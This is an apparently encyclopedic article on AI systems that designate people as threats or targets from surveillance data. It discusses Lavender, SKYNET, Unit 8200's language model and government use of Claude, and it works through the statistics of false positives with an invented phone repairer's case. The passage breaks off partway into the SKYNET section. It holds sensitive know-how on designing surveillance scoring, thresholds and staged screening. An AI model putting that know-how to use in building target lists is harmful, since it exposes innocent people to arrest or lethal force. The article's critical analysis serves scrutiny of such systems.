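# Automated threat designation: AI systems that infer from surveillance data who is a target

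## What automated threat designation is and how it works

Automated threat designation is the use of software to label particular people as militants, terrorists, suspects or other targets, based on data about their lives, such as whom they phone, where they sleep, which borders they cross and what they write online. Armies use these labels to choose whom to attack, police forces to choose whom to arrest or search, and border agencies to choose whom to question or keep off an aircraft. The software usually produces a target list, which is a list of people against whom an authority may act in one of these ways. When the software only recommends and a person formally decides, military writers call it a decision-support system.

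The idea is older than the machine learning now used to carry it out. Roger Clarke, an Australian researcher on information systems, warned in *Information technology and dataveillance* (1988) that data surveillance was supplanting conventional methods and needed better safeguards. In *Profiling* (1993), he gave a definition that still fits: investigators infer the traits of a class of person from past experience, then search their data for individuals who closely match. Whereas an ordinary inquiry gathers data about an existing suspect, profiling searches data about everybody to find suspects, who may have done nothing except match the profile. Clarke notes that by 1986 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had found most federal agencies using the technique, with profiles of drug dealers, arsonists and taxpayers who under-report their income.

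Some people who fit a profile do not belong to the class it describes. A person the system wrongly flags as a target is a false positive, and the harm to that person can range from a missed flight to death.

### One man's route onto a target list

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025) divides military targeting with such software into stages and finds that each can endanger civilians. An invented case illustrates the stages. Adem is 31, repairs phones for a living and rents a flat in a city where an armed group recruits. He has never had anything to do with the group.

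Officials first have to decide whom they are looking for. Wolf calls this legal qualification, and states still appear to do it without AI. Suppose they choose "members" of the armed group. The word could cover only fighters, or it could also include the group's bookkeepers, a clerk in a ministry it runs and a man who carried its flag at a funeral. Later tests will not expose the errors that a loose definition produces, because the system's testers use the same definition as its builders.

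In the collection stage, Adem's mobile operator supplies call logs and locations, cameras supply the movements of his van, and a housing office supplies his past addresses. Collection can also be far broader. The campaign group Privacy International obtained British files on bulk datasets through a legal case. Its legal officer, Millie Graham Wood, said the datasets could include medical records, financial data and even the petitions a person had signed (The Intercept, 2016). Most people in such datasets are unlikely to be of any security interest, according to a Guardian article reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, though the agencies argue that the data helps them identify potential terrorists. Adem's trouble begins when he lends a spare phone registered in his name to his brother-in-law, who does know people in the group. Every call on that phone is recorded as Adem's.

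Records also become outdated. After a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the site had been converted from military to civilian use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It is unclear whether AI played a part in that strike, and the target was a building rather than a person, but an old address or job title in a personal file can cause the same kind of error.

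Data fusion then joins the records from different sources into one profile of each person. Much of the promised benefit comes from this step. A study by RUSI, a London defence institute, found that AI methods can identify connections across large, varied datasets that human operators would otherwise miss. But the matching is often a guess, because names have several spellings, birth dates contain typing errors and identity numbers go missing. Another Adem, born the same year in the next town, crossed a border four times last spring. If the matching program treats the two men as one, it adds those journeys to the phone repairer's profile, and nothing there shows a reader that the records belong to two people.

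Next, the system reduces the profile to features, which are measurable traits such as the number of handsets a person used in a year. Wolf distinguishes legally determinative features, which make someone a lawful target, from proxy features, which tend to accompany them. Carrying munitions for an armed group is legally determinative. A uniform is a proxy, and a very good one in a war between regular armies. Members of armed groups who live among civilians avoid such clear signs, so a system has to combine many weak proxies. Wolf cites press reports that Israel used proxies such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Adem matches all three. The residents' group for his building includes a militant, he tests customers' SIM cards in his own handsets, and he has moved twice in a year because his landlords sold up.

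The software calculates a risk score from the features, a number that ranks people by how closely their data resemble those of known targets. In Wolf's example, which uses ten proxies, 90 per cent of people who show all ten are targets. With nine the figure might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which is missing, and with eight it might be 70. A single contrary trait can outweigh the rest. In a variant of the example, being female cuts the probability to 0.1 per cent. Real scores seldom correspond so clearly to probabilities. A score of 87 out of 100 ranks Adem above a man with 60, but it doesn't give the probability that he is a militant unless somebody has checked people with similar scores against ground truth, the best available knowledge of who is a target.

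Somebody must also choose a threshold, the score above which a person goes on the list. They may choose it out of caution or to meet a demand for names. In +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, an intelligence source described division commanders in the West Bank who sometimes just wanted 100 arrests a month. If a commander with that quota works down a ranked list, the threshold becomes the hundredth person's score, whatever it is. Adem's score of 87 is high enough to put him on the list in either case.

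A list can omit information that the score contained. If the entry holds only a name and the word "member", an officer cannot distinguish Adem from a man whom several informants have identified. Copies of the entry in other agencies' files may stay wrong after the original is corrected. At the review stage, an officer opens Adem's file, finds the calls, the border crossings and the WhatsApp group, and correctly judges them consistent with the label, because they are the same faulty records that produced the score.

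Before anyone acts on a list compiled from data, Wolf points out, someone must also establish that the person at a certain place is the person on the list. By contrast, a soldier who meets an enemy in uniform can classify and locate him at a glance. If the police track Adem by his spare phone, they will raid his brother-in-law's home. If they then record everyone they arrest as a confirmed member, the next version of the model will treat the mistake as a known case.

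### Rules, scores and questions

The oldest way to turn a profile into a label is a written rule. An official sets conditions, such as two calls to a listed number and a border crossing within 30 days, and the software returns everyone who meets them. Decision-support systems of the 1970s relied on decision trees of this general kind, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems. Anyone with access can read a rule and see why a person met it. Its weakness is that it depends on its author's assumptions. Clarke observed that people who write profiles bring their own theories about which kinds of people offend, and that authorities hold more data on poorer people because they apply for benefits more often.

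In statistical scoring, developers supply records of known members of the class, and a program works out which traits set them apart. The best-known example is Lavender, which reportedly rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. Confirmed members are few, and nobody knows the status of everyone else. Researchers call training on such data positive-unlabelled learning. Developers cannot treat all unlabelled people as innocent, because some are undiscovered members, and the confirmed members may differ from those who escaped notice. According to Wolf, if the known targets come mostly from one ethnic group and the civilians in the training data from another, the program may use signs of ethnicity as a proxy for being a target, and will then wrongly flag civilians who share the targets' background.

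More recently, analysts have begun to ask open-ended questions of large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text and can search, translate and summarise records in ordinary language. The +972 investigation found that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was training such a model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance of Palestinians, so that officers could ask about specific individuals. The reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it. Sources told them that smaller language models were already being used to find people whose words suggested "troublemaking" and to predict who might throw stones at soldiers. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, said officers would be able to ask whether two people had ever met, but warned that such models sometimes give nonsensical answers.

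An agency no longer has to build its own model to designate threats. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic detailed several cases of governments using its Claude models to surveil people. *Один человек вместо разведотдела. ИИ резко удешевляет государственную слежку* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report, describes the output as ready-made target lists. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026) warns that the Pentagon could use its access to commercial language models to surveil Americans. Defense One (2026) describes Claude as one part of the larger Maven Smart System at US Central Command, so accounts of Claude "choosing targets" for the US military are too simple. The Decoder relays a Washington Post report that this system suggested hundreds of targets in the war against Iran, but it is unclear whether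 any of them were named individuals.

Questions are harder to audit than rules or scores. An auditor can run a rule or a scoring model on people whose status is known and count the mistakes. A question typed once about one district gives the auditor much less to test, because a colleague might word it differently and get different names. To measure the errors, the agency would have to log the questions and answers and check a sample by other means.

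A single system can also combine these methods. Palantir, a US software company, markets a platform named MetaConstellation. By the company's own account, as relayed by Wood and colleagues, the platform combines trained models with alerts based on user-defined rules and an interface for questions in plain English. All three may contribute to the selection of a name.

### Neighbouring technologies

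Threat designation infers what someone is, such as a militant or a smuggler, rather than recognising who they are. Face matching and licence-plate readers, which are cameras that record the plate, place and time of passing vehicles, are recognition tools. Clearview AI, a US company that claims to have collected 10 billion images of faces, sells face matching. Recognition and designation can fail independently, so a camera can correctly identify a man at a checkpoint as Adem while a list wrongly labels him a militant. They also work together, as when a plate reader recognises a van and software flags its route as similar to a smuggler's. That alert is threat designation because it is an inference about the driver.

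Crime forecasting that sends patrols to particular streets does not identify individuals, so it falls outside the subject unless it also ranks residents. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human input at the time, are also outside it. Simple versions, such as missiles that home in on radar stations, have existed for decades. Wood and colleagues think most of the worry about autonomous weapons concerns reliability. Software that nominates targets for people to approve has the same reliability problem and adds another, because it lets those people leave the judgement about who may die to the software.

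Wood and colleagues also distinguish systems that nominate targets from those that process intelligence, for example by translating intercepted calls. The distinction is useful but slight, as they partly concede in a note, because both kinds of system can make the same mistake and differ only in how their output is used. If a translation program misreads a harmless local expression as a threat, the error can affect a score even if no one considered the program a targeting system.

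### Counting the errors

Suppose a system screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are targets, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the screened population who are targets, here 100 in 10,000, or 1 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets whom the system flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged people who are targets, here 80 of 278, or about 29 per cent. So a system with a false positive rate of 2 per cent has produced a list on which 71 per cent of the people are not targets.

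An official could truthfully quote either figure, so an "error rate" means little unless its denominator is given. Even careful writers sometimes switch between the two. Wolf first defines the rate of false positives as the rate at which non-targets are classed as targets, but later gives it as 1 in 100 for a group in which 99 per cent are targets, which is a statement about precision.

Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed targets but increases the number of people wrongly flagged. In Wolf's illustration, 99 per cent of the people who show every proxy feature are targets, but only half of all targets show every one, so a system that requires a full match misses the other half. Accepting a 90 per cent match finds more of them but also flags more civilians. If a lower threshold caught 95 of the 100 targets in the table but also flagged 990 non-targets, the list would grow from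 278 names to 1,085 and precision would fall to about 9 per cent.

### Degrees of human review

Some systems act on a flag without human review, as when a booking system withholds a boarding pass. Review is nominal when a person approves each name but lacks the time, information or authority to reject it. Substantive review requires all three and, in practice, some evidence that did not come from the system.

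Wolf measures a reviewer's contribution by the detection rate, the share of the system's false positives that the reviewer catches. If reviewers caught half of the 198 false positives in the table and rejected no correct names, precision would rise from 29 to about 45 per cent, but 179 names would remain, more than half of them wrong.

How a reviewer might reach such a rate depends on the kind of check. In what Wolf calls a plausibility test, the reviewer looks at the proposed target and some of the underlying data and asks whether the label looks right. This could catch a garbled record or an absurd inference, but it would probably not save Adem, whose file is coherent even though it is wrong. The test is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. Alternatively, the reviewer can check a feature that the software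 has not used. An officer who visited Adem's shop, or asked who carried the spare phone, would have a fair chance of finding the error. A weak extra feature helps much less. Confirming that a target is male, the check reported for Lavender, can only protect women whom the system flagged by mistake.

PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026) makes the stronger claim that decision-support systems make meaningful human control impossible. The software itself doesn't do this, since an army could give its reviewers a day for each name. Wolf also sees no intrinsic reason why classification with AI must produce more false positives than classification without it. The claim is more plausible as a prediction about how armies will use the software, because longer checks mean fewer targets per reviewer, and speed is a large part of why armies want these systems.

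### What outsiders can know

Around 1990, Clarke found that agencies, particularly in Australia, invoked exemptions when they received enquiries or freedom of information requests about their data matching, and that they were even more secretive about profiling. Agencies have not become much more open since. In November 2026, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* set out what the group could establish about intelligence services, with a focus on Britain. The services appear to use AI to gather and interpret vast amounts of public and private data, and the tools can likely analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify targets. Privacy International's fuller report of the same title also lists summarising, translation and profiling as likely uses.

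Privacy International's findings are tentative because it worked from leaks, procurement requests and public statements, and filled gaps with assumptions based on other countries' practice and what the tools can do. Its evidence on money and intent is firmer. In 2025 the British government allocated an extra £330 million over four years to a fund for national security technology, and in 2024 the then heads of the CIA and MI6 said their agencies used AI to summarise and to find key information in large amounts of data. None of this proves that a British agency scores individuals as Adem's imaginary government does, and outsiders have few means of finding out because the agencies are exempt from several ordinary legal safeguards.

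Other evidence is also incomplete. Anyone who knows the base rate and false positive rate can calculate what share of people a system will wrongly flag, without access to secrets, but agencies rarely publish either number. Leaked documents can reveal a system's features and thresholds, but only at one date, and they may describe a trial that went no further. Soldiers and analysts who talk to reporters know how colleagues used the output, but each saw only part of the process and most speak anonymously, so outsiders cannot easily check one account against another.

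Official counts cover far more people than experiments or court records, but the agency chooses what to count, and the number of matches or complaints doesn't show how many designations were correct. Experiments can measure accuracy because the researchers set the right answers in advance, but the volunteers face neither the workload of the real job nor the fear of letting an attacker through. Court records give the most detail about individual errors because a judge can order an agency to explain itself, but almost all of them come from people who survived, found out they were on a list and could afford to sue.

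## What probability theory says about false positives

The precision of a target list depends on the base rate, the false positive rate and the system's sensitivity, which is the share of actual targets that it flags. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, combines the three.

### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. A population of N people contains b × N targets, and the system flags s × b × N of them. It also flags f × (1 − b) × N of the non-targets. Dividing the flagged targets by everyone flagged cancels N and gives:

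precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies the formula to two invented screenings of a million people. In the first, 3 per cent are targets, and the system flags 90 per cent of them and 10 per cent of everyone else. In the second, only 100 people are targets, and a much better system flags 99 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | First case | Second case |
| --- | --- | --- |
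| Targets in the population | 30,000 | 100 |
| Targets flagged | 27,000 | 99 |
| Targets missed | 3,000 | 1 |
| Non-targets flagged | 97,000 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 21.8% | 1.0% |
| People labelled correctly | 90% | 99% |

The second system is more accurate than the first, but a smaller share of the people it flags are targets. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a target by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. In the first case, it multiplies them by 9, which raises them from 3:97 to 27:97. In the second, it multiplies them by 99, but they start at 1:9,999 and rise only to about 1:101. For most of the people on the second list to be targets, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

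Calling the first system "90 per cent accurate" could mean that it catches 90 per cent of targets, clears 90 per cent of non-targets or labels 90 per cent of the whole population correctly. All three are true, yet nearly four in five names on its list are wrong. The third is an especially poor measure, because a program that flagged nobody would label 97 per cent of the first population correctly and 99.99 per cent of the second.

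A listener will probably take the phrase to mean yet another thing, that 90 per cent of the flagged people are targets. To achieve that while catching 27,000 targets, the first system could flag at most 3,000 non-targets instead of 97,000, which is a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent. The 10 per cent error rate that intelligence sources reported for Lavender is ambiguous in the same way.

### Coincidences among a thousand attributes

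Both cases assume a false positive rate. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), Pollanen, a mathematician at Trent University in Canada, derives one from a simple hypothetical screening system. The system checks 1,000 yes-or-no attributes of each person, such as whether they visited a suspicious place or made a suspicious payment, and raises an alert about anyone who matches 15 or more. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching any one attribute by accident.

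This system accepts a match on any 15 of the 1,000 attributes, and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15. An innocent person is therefore far more likely to match than if the 15 attributes were named in advance, when the probability would be 0.005 to the fifteenth power, or about 3 in 10^35.

The average innocent person makes 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 accidental matches. When a total is made up of many rare and independent events, the Poisson distribution describes it closely, and the probability of exactly j matches is e^−5 × 5^j / j!. That comes to 0.0157 per cent for 15 matches, 0.0049 per cent for 16 and 0.0014 per cent for 17, and the later terms shrink quickly. Together they make 0.0226 per cent, so a city of a million innocent people yields about 226 false alerts. (The exact binomial formula, which the Poisson approximates, gives about 216.)

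Pollanen counts a system as unreliable once it will probably flag at least one innocent person. That happens at a critical population size of roughly one divided by the chance of a false alert, here about 4,400 people. The paper's general formula for this size is √λ × e^(λD), where λ is the average number of accidental matches, c is the threshold divided by λ, and D is c ln c − c + 1. With λ at 5 and c at 3, the formula gives about 1,500 rather than 4,400, because Pollanen means it to be right only up to a constant factor. The formula is useful because its exponential shows that modest changes to the system have enormous effects. If the agency doubles its data to 2,000 attributes and leaves the threshold at 15, the average innocent person makes 10 accidental matches and false alerts rise from 226 to about 83,000 per million.

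Pollanen's claim that no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure beyond a critical scale is stronger than the model supports. If the agency keeps its 1,000 attributes but raises the threshold from 15 to 20, the expected number of false alerts drops to about a third of one person per million. With 2,000 attributes and a threshold of 30, it is slightly lower still. A higher threshold also misses more targets, but the model can't be used to estimate how many, because Pollanen assumes that everyone screened is innocent and leaves the detection of real targets to separate analysis. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, describes the political form of this trade-off, in which a low threshold provokes a backlash from people wrongly repressed, a high one leaves blind spots, and rulers, most visibly in China, swing between the two.

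Counting even one false alert as failure is also a strict standard. The model's false positive rate of 0.02 per cent is more than 40 times lower than the 1 per cent in the second case above. If the city contained 100 targets and 90 of them crossed the threshold, 28 per cent of the alerts would be correct. Alerts with that accuracy would be useless as grounds for an air strike, but they might help a detective.

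The most important assumption is that a person's matches are independent of one another. Real matches cluster, because a man who drives past one suspicious address every morning probably drives past its neighbours too. Suppose that the 1,000 attributes form 200 groups of five, and that anyone who matches one member of a group matches all five. The average is still five matches, but a person now needs to match only three groups to reach 15, and about 80,000 in every million innocent people will do so. Pollanen makes the same point with a rough estimate that location data from 10,000 cells of a city carry only as much information as 64 independent observations. The effect was milder in Pollanen's trial with 15 traits from US census records, where 5.9 per cent of people matched six or more, compared with the 3.7 per cent predicted by the Poisson formula.

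Independence between people matters less. Pollanen argues that shared events such as mass gatherings would make a false alert somewhere in the population more likely than the model implies. That is true if the events raise each person's chance of a false alert. If they only make people's false alerts coincide, the average number of false alerts stays at 226, but the chance of at least one falls because the alerts are clustered.

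The model also counts every match equally, which a competent developer would not do. An attribute shared by half of all targets and 0.5 per cent of innocent people multiplies the odds that a person is a target by 100. If only 1 per cent of targets shared it, it would double the odds. Two independent attributes of the first kind would raise a person's chance of being a target from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2. Weighted scores can therefore do far better than Pollanen's count if the weights are right. Pollanen did not test the model against operational systems, whose data are usually secret, so the figure of 226 shows how coincidences accumulate and is not an estimate for any real agency.

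### Groups under closer watch

Pollanen's most useful result is that innocent people are much more likely to be flagged when an agency holds more data about them. In a smaller example, a system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 attributes, and two neighbourhoods have 100,000 innocent residents each. Residents have a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each attribute in the lightly watched neighbourhood and a 2 per cent chance in the heavily watched one. The first neighbourhood produces about 1,400 false alerts and the second about 32,300, so a fourfold difference in exposure leads to a 23-fold difference in false alerts.

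Raising the threshold for everyone reduces the total number of false alerts but worsens the imbalance between groups. At a threshold of six, false alerts fall to about 1,660, and all but one or two are in the heavily watched neighbourhood. In the census trial, the group with the most matches was four times as likely to set off an alert as the group with the fewest at a threshold of three, and 107 times as likely at seven. The traits used in that trial included being married and being self-employed, so it illustrates the mathematics and not the behaviour of any police force.

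Pollanen infers that only equal surveillance can produce equal outcomes. The argument is sound if both neighbourhoods have the same threshold, but an agency could set different ones. With a threshold of six in the heavily watched neighbourhood and three in the other, the false positive rates are 1.7 and 1.4 per cent. Pollanen concedes that separate thresholds might equalise the rates but objects that they merely write the unequal surveillance into the rules. An innocent resident would presumably still prefer separate thresholds. A harder objection is the practical one that an agency would have to demand more evidence against residents of the neighbourhood it suspects most.

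### Learning from a few known targets

The weights in a score usually come from records of people whose status is known. *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), part of a counter-terrorism study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, explains that setting them normally requires a substantial number of correctly labelled examples of both what the system should flag and what it should not. It gives airport baggage screening as a case where such examples are available. Many passengers pack forbidden objects by accident, an inspector who opens a bag learns whether the alarm was right, and staff can open a random sample of cleared bags to see what the machine missed. The committee knew of no comparable data set of terrorists and non-terrorists.

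Positive-unlabelled learning does not require confirmed non-targets. In its simplest form, developers train a program to separate the confirmed targets from everybody else, so the program estimates the probability that a person is a confirmed target. If the confirmed targets are a random sample of all targets, dividing that probability by the share of targets the agency has confirmed gives the probability that the person is a target.

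Nobody knows what share of all militants an agency has confirmed. Suppose it has confirmed 600 and believes there are 30,000, which would mean it has found 2 per cent. Among people with a certain profile, 1 per cent are confirmed militants. Dividing 1 per cent by 2 per cent implies that half the people with this profile are militants. If the true total is 15,000, the agency has found 4 per cent, and only a quarter of the people with this profile are militants. The program ranks people in the same order either way. Statisticians can estimate the share from the data, but only with further assumptions, such as that everyone with a particular profile is a militant.

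An army mostly confirms the militants it can catch or overhear, so confirmed targets are not a random sample of militants. They may be the careless ones with traceable phones. A program trained on them will learn their habits, and may be better at finding civilians with similar habits than at finding careful militants.

Some of the confirmed cases will also be wrong, as when the police arrest someone like Adem, the phone repairer in the earlier example, and record him as a member. Such mistakes make both the program and the test of it less reliable. Suppose that developers run the program on 100 confirmed cases set aside for testing, and it flags 90. If ten of the 100 labels are wrong, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 89 to 100 per cent, and the test counts every innocent person among the 90 as a success.

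The lack of confirmed negatives is a more serious problem. In the first case above, the system flagged 124,000 people. If the authorities had confirmed 600 of the 30,000 targets and the system caught 90 per cent of them, 540 of the flagged people would be confirmed targets. Counting everyone else flagged as an error gives a precision of 0.4 per cent, while counting them all as undiscovered militants gives 100 per cent. The true figure is 21.8 per cent, but it can't be worked out from the labels alone. Testing the system on people who are certainly innocent, such as serving civil servants, helps little. They seldom resemble militants, so the measured false positive rate will be lower than the rate among militants' neighbours and cousins. The published error rates of SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme, have the same problem.

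The committee considered having intelligence officers label tens of thousands of records by hand, but a program trained on those labels would at best learn to imitate the officers. The officers would find few people of interest, and if they loosened the definition to find more, the program would learn to produce more false positives.

### What a check of 300 names can establish

A more direct way to measure precision is to investigate a random sample of the people on the list. The National Research Council calls this straightforward in some sense but labor-intensive. Suppose that investigators look into 300 flagged people and find that 30 are not targets. The best estimate of the error rate is 10 per cent, but another 300 names would have given a somewhat different count. The standard error is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 300, or 1.7 percentage points. Going about two standard errors either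 way gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 13 per cent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples.

On a list of 20,000 names, this means that between about 1,300 and 2,700 people are wrongly listed. To halve the width of this interval, investigators would have to check four times as many people, 1,200 instead of 300.

The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of names. It is valid only if the investigators drew the sample at random and know the truth about each person. If they only reread the files that produced the scores, they will miss the error in a coherent but mistaken file like Adem's. If they recognised only half of the errors, the 30 they found would mean there were really 60, and the true error rate would be about 20 per cent, well outside the interval. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around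 the wrong number.

Such a check measures the error among flagged people, so it reveals neither the false positive rate nor the number of targets missed. To estimate the number missed, investigators would have to examine a large sample of the people the system had cleared, because few of them are targets. In the first case, 3,000 of the 876,000 people not flagged are targets, so a sample of 300 would contain one on average and often none. Finding none would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1 per cent, or nearly 9,000 missed targets.

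The 10 per cent result also applies only to the threshold and period for which it was measured, so it no longer holds once analysts lower the threshold to produce more names.

### The data-mining dispute of the 2000s

Most of these arguments first appeared in public after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when US agencies considered searching the whole population's records for signs of terrorist planning. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) made the best-known case against it. Jeff Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They objected to prediction, meaning the search for unknown terrorists by statistical pattern, but not to searches that start from a known suspect and follow his links to others. They pointed out that two of the hijackers were on a watchlist before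 the attacks, and that one of those two was in the San Diego telephone directory.

In "Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining" (2006), Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper argued that terrorist attacks have no pattern for data mining to find. Companies that hunt for fraud learn from many thousands of cases a year, while major terrorist attacks occur once or twice every few years and differ in planning and execution. Jonas and Harper also argued that a screen with a 1 per cent false positive rate, applied to 300 million Americans, would flag about 3 million innocent people, and that following up those leads would leave investigators less time for real ones.

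Jonas and Harper give one real example, a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, compiled in the days after the September 11 attacks. Asher searched for people whose characteristics, including their ethnicity and religion, might suggest ties to terrorists. His final list had 1,200 names, five of them hijackers. Jonas and Harper call this a false positive rate above 99 per cent, but the usual term is precision, which was 0.4 per cent if nobody else on the list was a terrorist. They regard the result as proof that the method fails even with hindsight.

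By the same figures, a person on Asher's list was some 65,000 times as likely to be a hijacker as a person picked at random, since there were only 19 hijackers among nearly 300 million people. A list that good would have been well worth an investigator's time in August 2001. But Asher drew it up in September, after the attackers and their methods were known, so it shows little about how well a forecast would have worked.

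The National Research Council's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2008) agreed with Jonas and Harper on the main point, judging automated terrorist identification "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Without a definite pattern to look for, software can only search for unusual behaviour, and ordinary people often do unusual things, such as travelling to new places, withdrawing more money than they have before and telephoning strangers. The committee's appendix on data mining adds that the more kinds of behaviour an analyst considers together, the more likely any given person is to look odd. Pollanen reached a similar result 17 years later. The committee still thought that software might help people decide where to spend scarce investigative effort, as long as no one made an arrest or a search solely because of its output.

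The argument about training data has held up less well than the one about base rates. Jonas and Harper were writing about attacks inside the United States, which were very rare. An army that has fought the same armed group for years may hold records of thousands of the group's members, and membership follows more regular patterns than attacks do. The base-rate argument is also limited, because the 1 per cent was only an illustration. A system that flagged one innocent person in a million would flag 300 Americans, which the FBI could manage. Bayes' rule gives the false positive rate that a useful system would need, but only measurement can show whether a real system achieves it. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, a set of written answers to the Senate, Harper (2007) acknowledged that secrecy made it difficult to tell which programmes used data mining or whether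 it worked.

### Screening in stages

Taipale (2007), the head of a small research centre on technology policy, replied directly to Jonas and Harper in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, his testimony at a Senate hearing in January 2007. He accepted the arithmetic and gave a starker example, in which a 99.9 per cent accurate screen of the US population flags 2,997 terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people. But he said nobody sensible would run one test on one database and act on every positive result. He said a real system would start with a group at higher risk, apply an inexpensive test, and collect more data only about the people it flagged.

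Taipale's example begins with all frequent-flyer accounts. A first pass picks out accounts that several people share, and a second keeps only those with a user linked to a suspect, for example by a telephone number that suspects have used. The example matches a real case, since one of the hijackers had booked his ticket with another hijacker's frequent-flyer number. Because there are few past attacks to train a model on, Taipale proposed training several separate models on more common activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases, and combining their results.

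In the second case above, the first test leaves 99 targets and 9,999 non-targets. If a second test is just as good and its errors are independent of the first's, it leaves 98 targets and about 100 non-targets, which raises precision from 1 to about 50 per cent. A third such test leaves 97 targets and one non-target.

That last result is unrealistic because it again assumes independence. If both tests use the same telephone records, an innocent man who failed the first because of a borrowed phone will probably fail the second for the same reason. Suppose that half of the 9,999 do. Then about 5,000 non-targets remain beside the 98 targets, and precision is only 2 per cent. So a second stage, like a human review, helps most when it draws on new evidence. Taipale cites research on model systems in which staged screening greatly reduced false positives and missed almost no one, partly by following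 the links of confirmed targets to recover people whom an earlier stage had cleared, though he says that real systems need further research. Following links can also bring in innocent people, since relatives and customers of militants have links to them as well.

### Higher base rates in war

The share of false positives can remain high even in a war zone, where the base rate is much higher than in a peaceful country. *Until Proven Guilty*, a column by Savage and Wainer (2008) in a statistics magazine, works through an example of each. For the United States, it assumes 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people and a wiretapping program that is right 99 per cent of the time. About 999 of every 1,000 people the program reported would be innocent. The column then assumes a country in which insurgents make up 10 per cent of the population and targeting intelligence is right 90 per cent of the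 time, about insurgents and civilians alike. Half of the people identified as insurgents would be civilians, so an army that called in air strikes on that basis would kill as many civilians as combatants.

The reply is therefore correct but incomplete. Being right half the time is far better than being right one time in a thousand, and if insurgents made up 20 per cent of the population, about 69 per cent of the people the same intelligence identified as insurgents would be insurgents. But an army can also raise the base rate on paper by widening its definition of a member to include clerks and bookkeepers, which improves the measured precision without sparing any civilians. The false positive rate may also rise when analysts narrow the search to districts where the armed group is strong, because civilians there share streets, families and chat groups with its members and are harder to tell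 apart from them than civilians elsewhere. A mistake is also far more serious in a war, because the person may be dead before anyone can correct it.

### The price of a second look

One could still reply that a false positive does little harm if someone can easily clear it up. Bank fraud software, for example, often stops honest customers, but the National Research Council notes that a few such errors don't matter because the bank can usually resolve them by contacting the customer. The bank also learns whether the alarm was right, which lets it improve the software.

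Taipale wanted to apply the same principle to counter-terrorism, so that a flag would be only a reason to look further, never proof of guilt or an automatic trigger for serious consequences. On those terms, a precision of 1 per cent can be acceptable. In the second case, a flagged person is still 98 times as likely to be a target as the average member of the population, and an agency with limited staff would rather start with flagged people than with people chosen at random.

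Whether the agency can check everyone it flags depends on how long each check takes. If an officer needs two working days to clear one name, the 10,098 names in the second case would occupy about 90 officers for a year to find 99 people. If ten minutes with a passport and a second database is enough, one officer could finish in about a year, but a quick check is the kind most likely to repeat the original mistake. The agency also can't phone a terrorism suspect to ask about the flag, as a bank can with a customer, because the call would warn him if he is guilty. To investigate him quietly, it has to read more of his private records, so even an innocent person whom it clears loses some privacy.

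## Leaked documents and dissected software: SKYNET and Xinjiang's police platform

Most of the error rates in the examples so far were invented, but real ones exist for SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda's couriers. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the agency's test results to journalists, and The Intercept (2015) published two slide presentations about the programme.

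### How SKYNET looked for couriers

The NSA was interested in couriers because they could lead it to al-Qaeda's leaders. Calling patterns had already helped the CIA follow one courier to Osama bin Laden's hiding place. In *SKYNET*, a set of slides dated June 2012 and published by The Intercept in 2015, NSA analysts asked whether they could use a handful of couriers' phones to find others that "behave similarly". They looked for strangers who used their phones in the same way, regardless of who had called whom. The search covered about 55 million phones, all those that had been seen in Pakistan and nowhere else except possibly Afghanistan.

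A companion presentation, which The Intercept posted on the same day, traces the data to bulk call records from major Pakistani telephone companies. Analysts could search these records for people who had gone from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, and see whom they called on arrival. They also looked for phones that only received calls, phones whose owners often switched them off, and frequent changes of SIM card or handset, which Adem, the phone repairer, would make every working day.

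The analysts described each phone with 80 features and got their best results with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The program builds each tree from a random part of the training records, as a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. One tree might check whether a phone had used more than a dozen masts in a week, and then whether it ever made outgoing calls. The phone's score is typically the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

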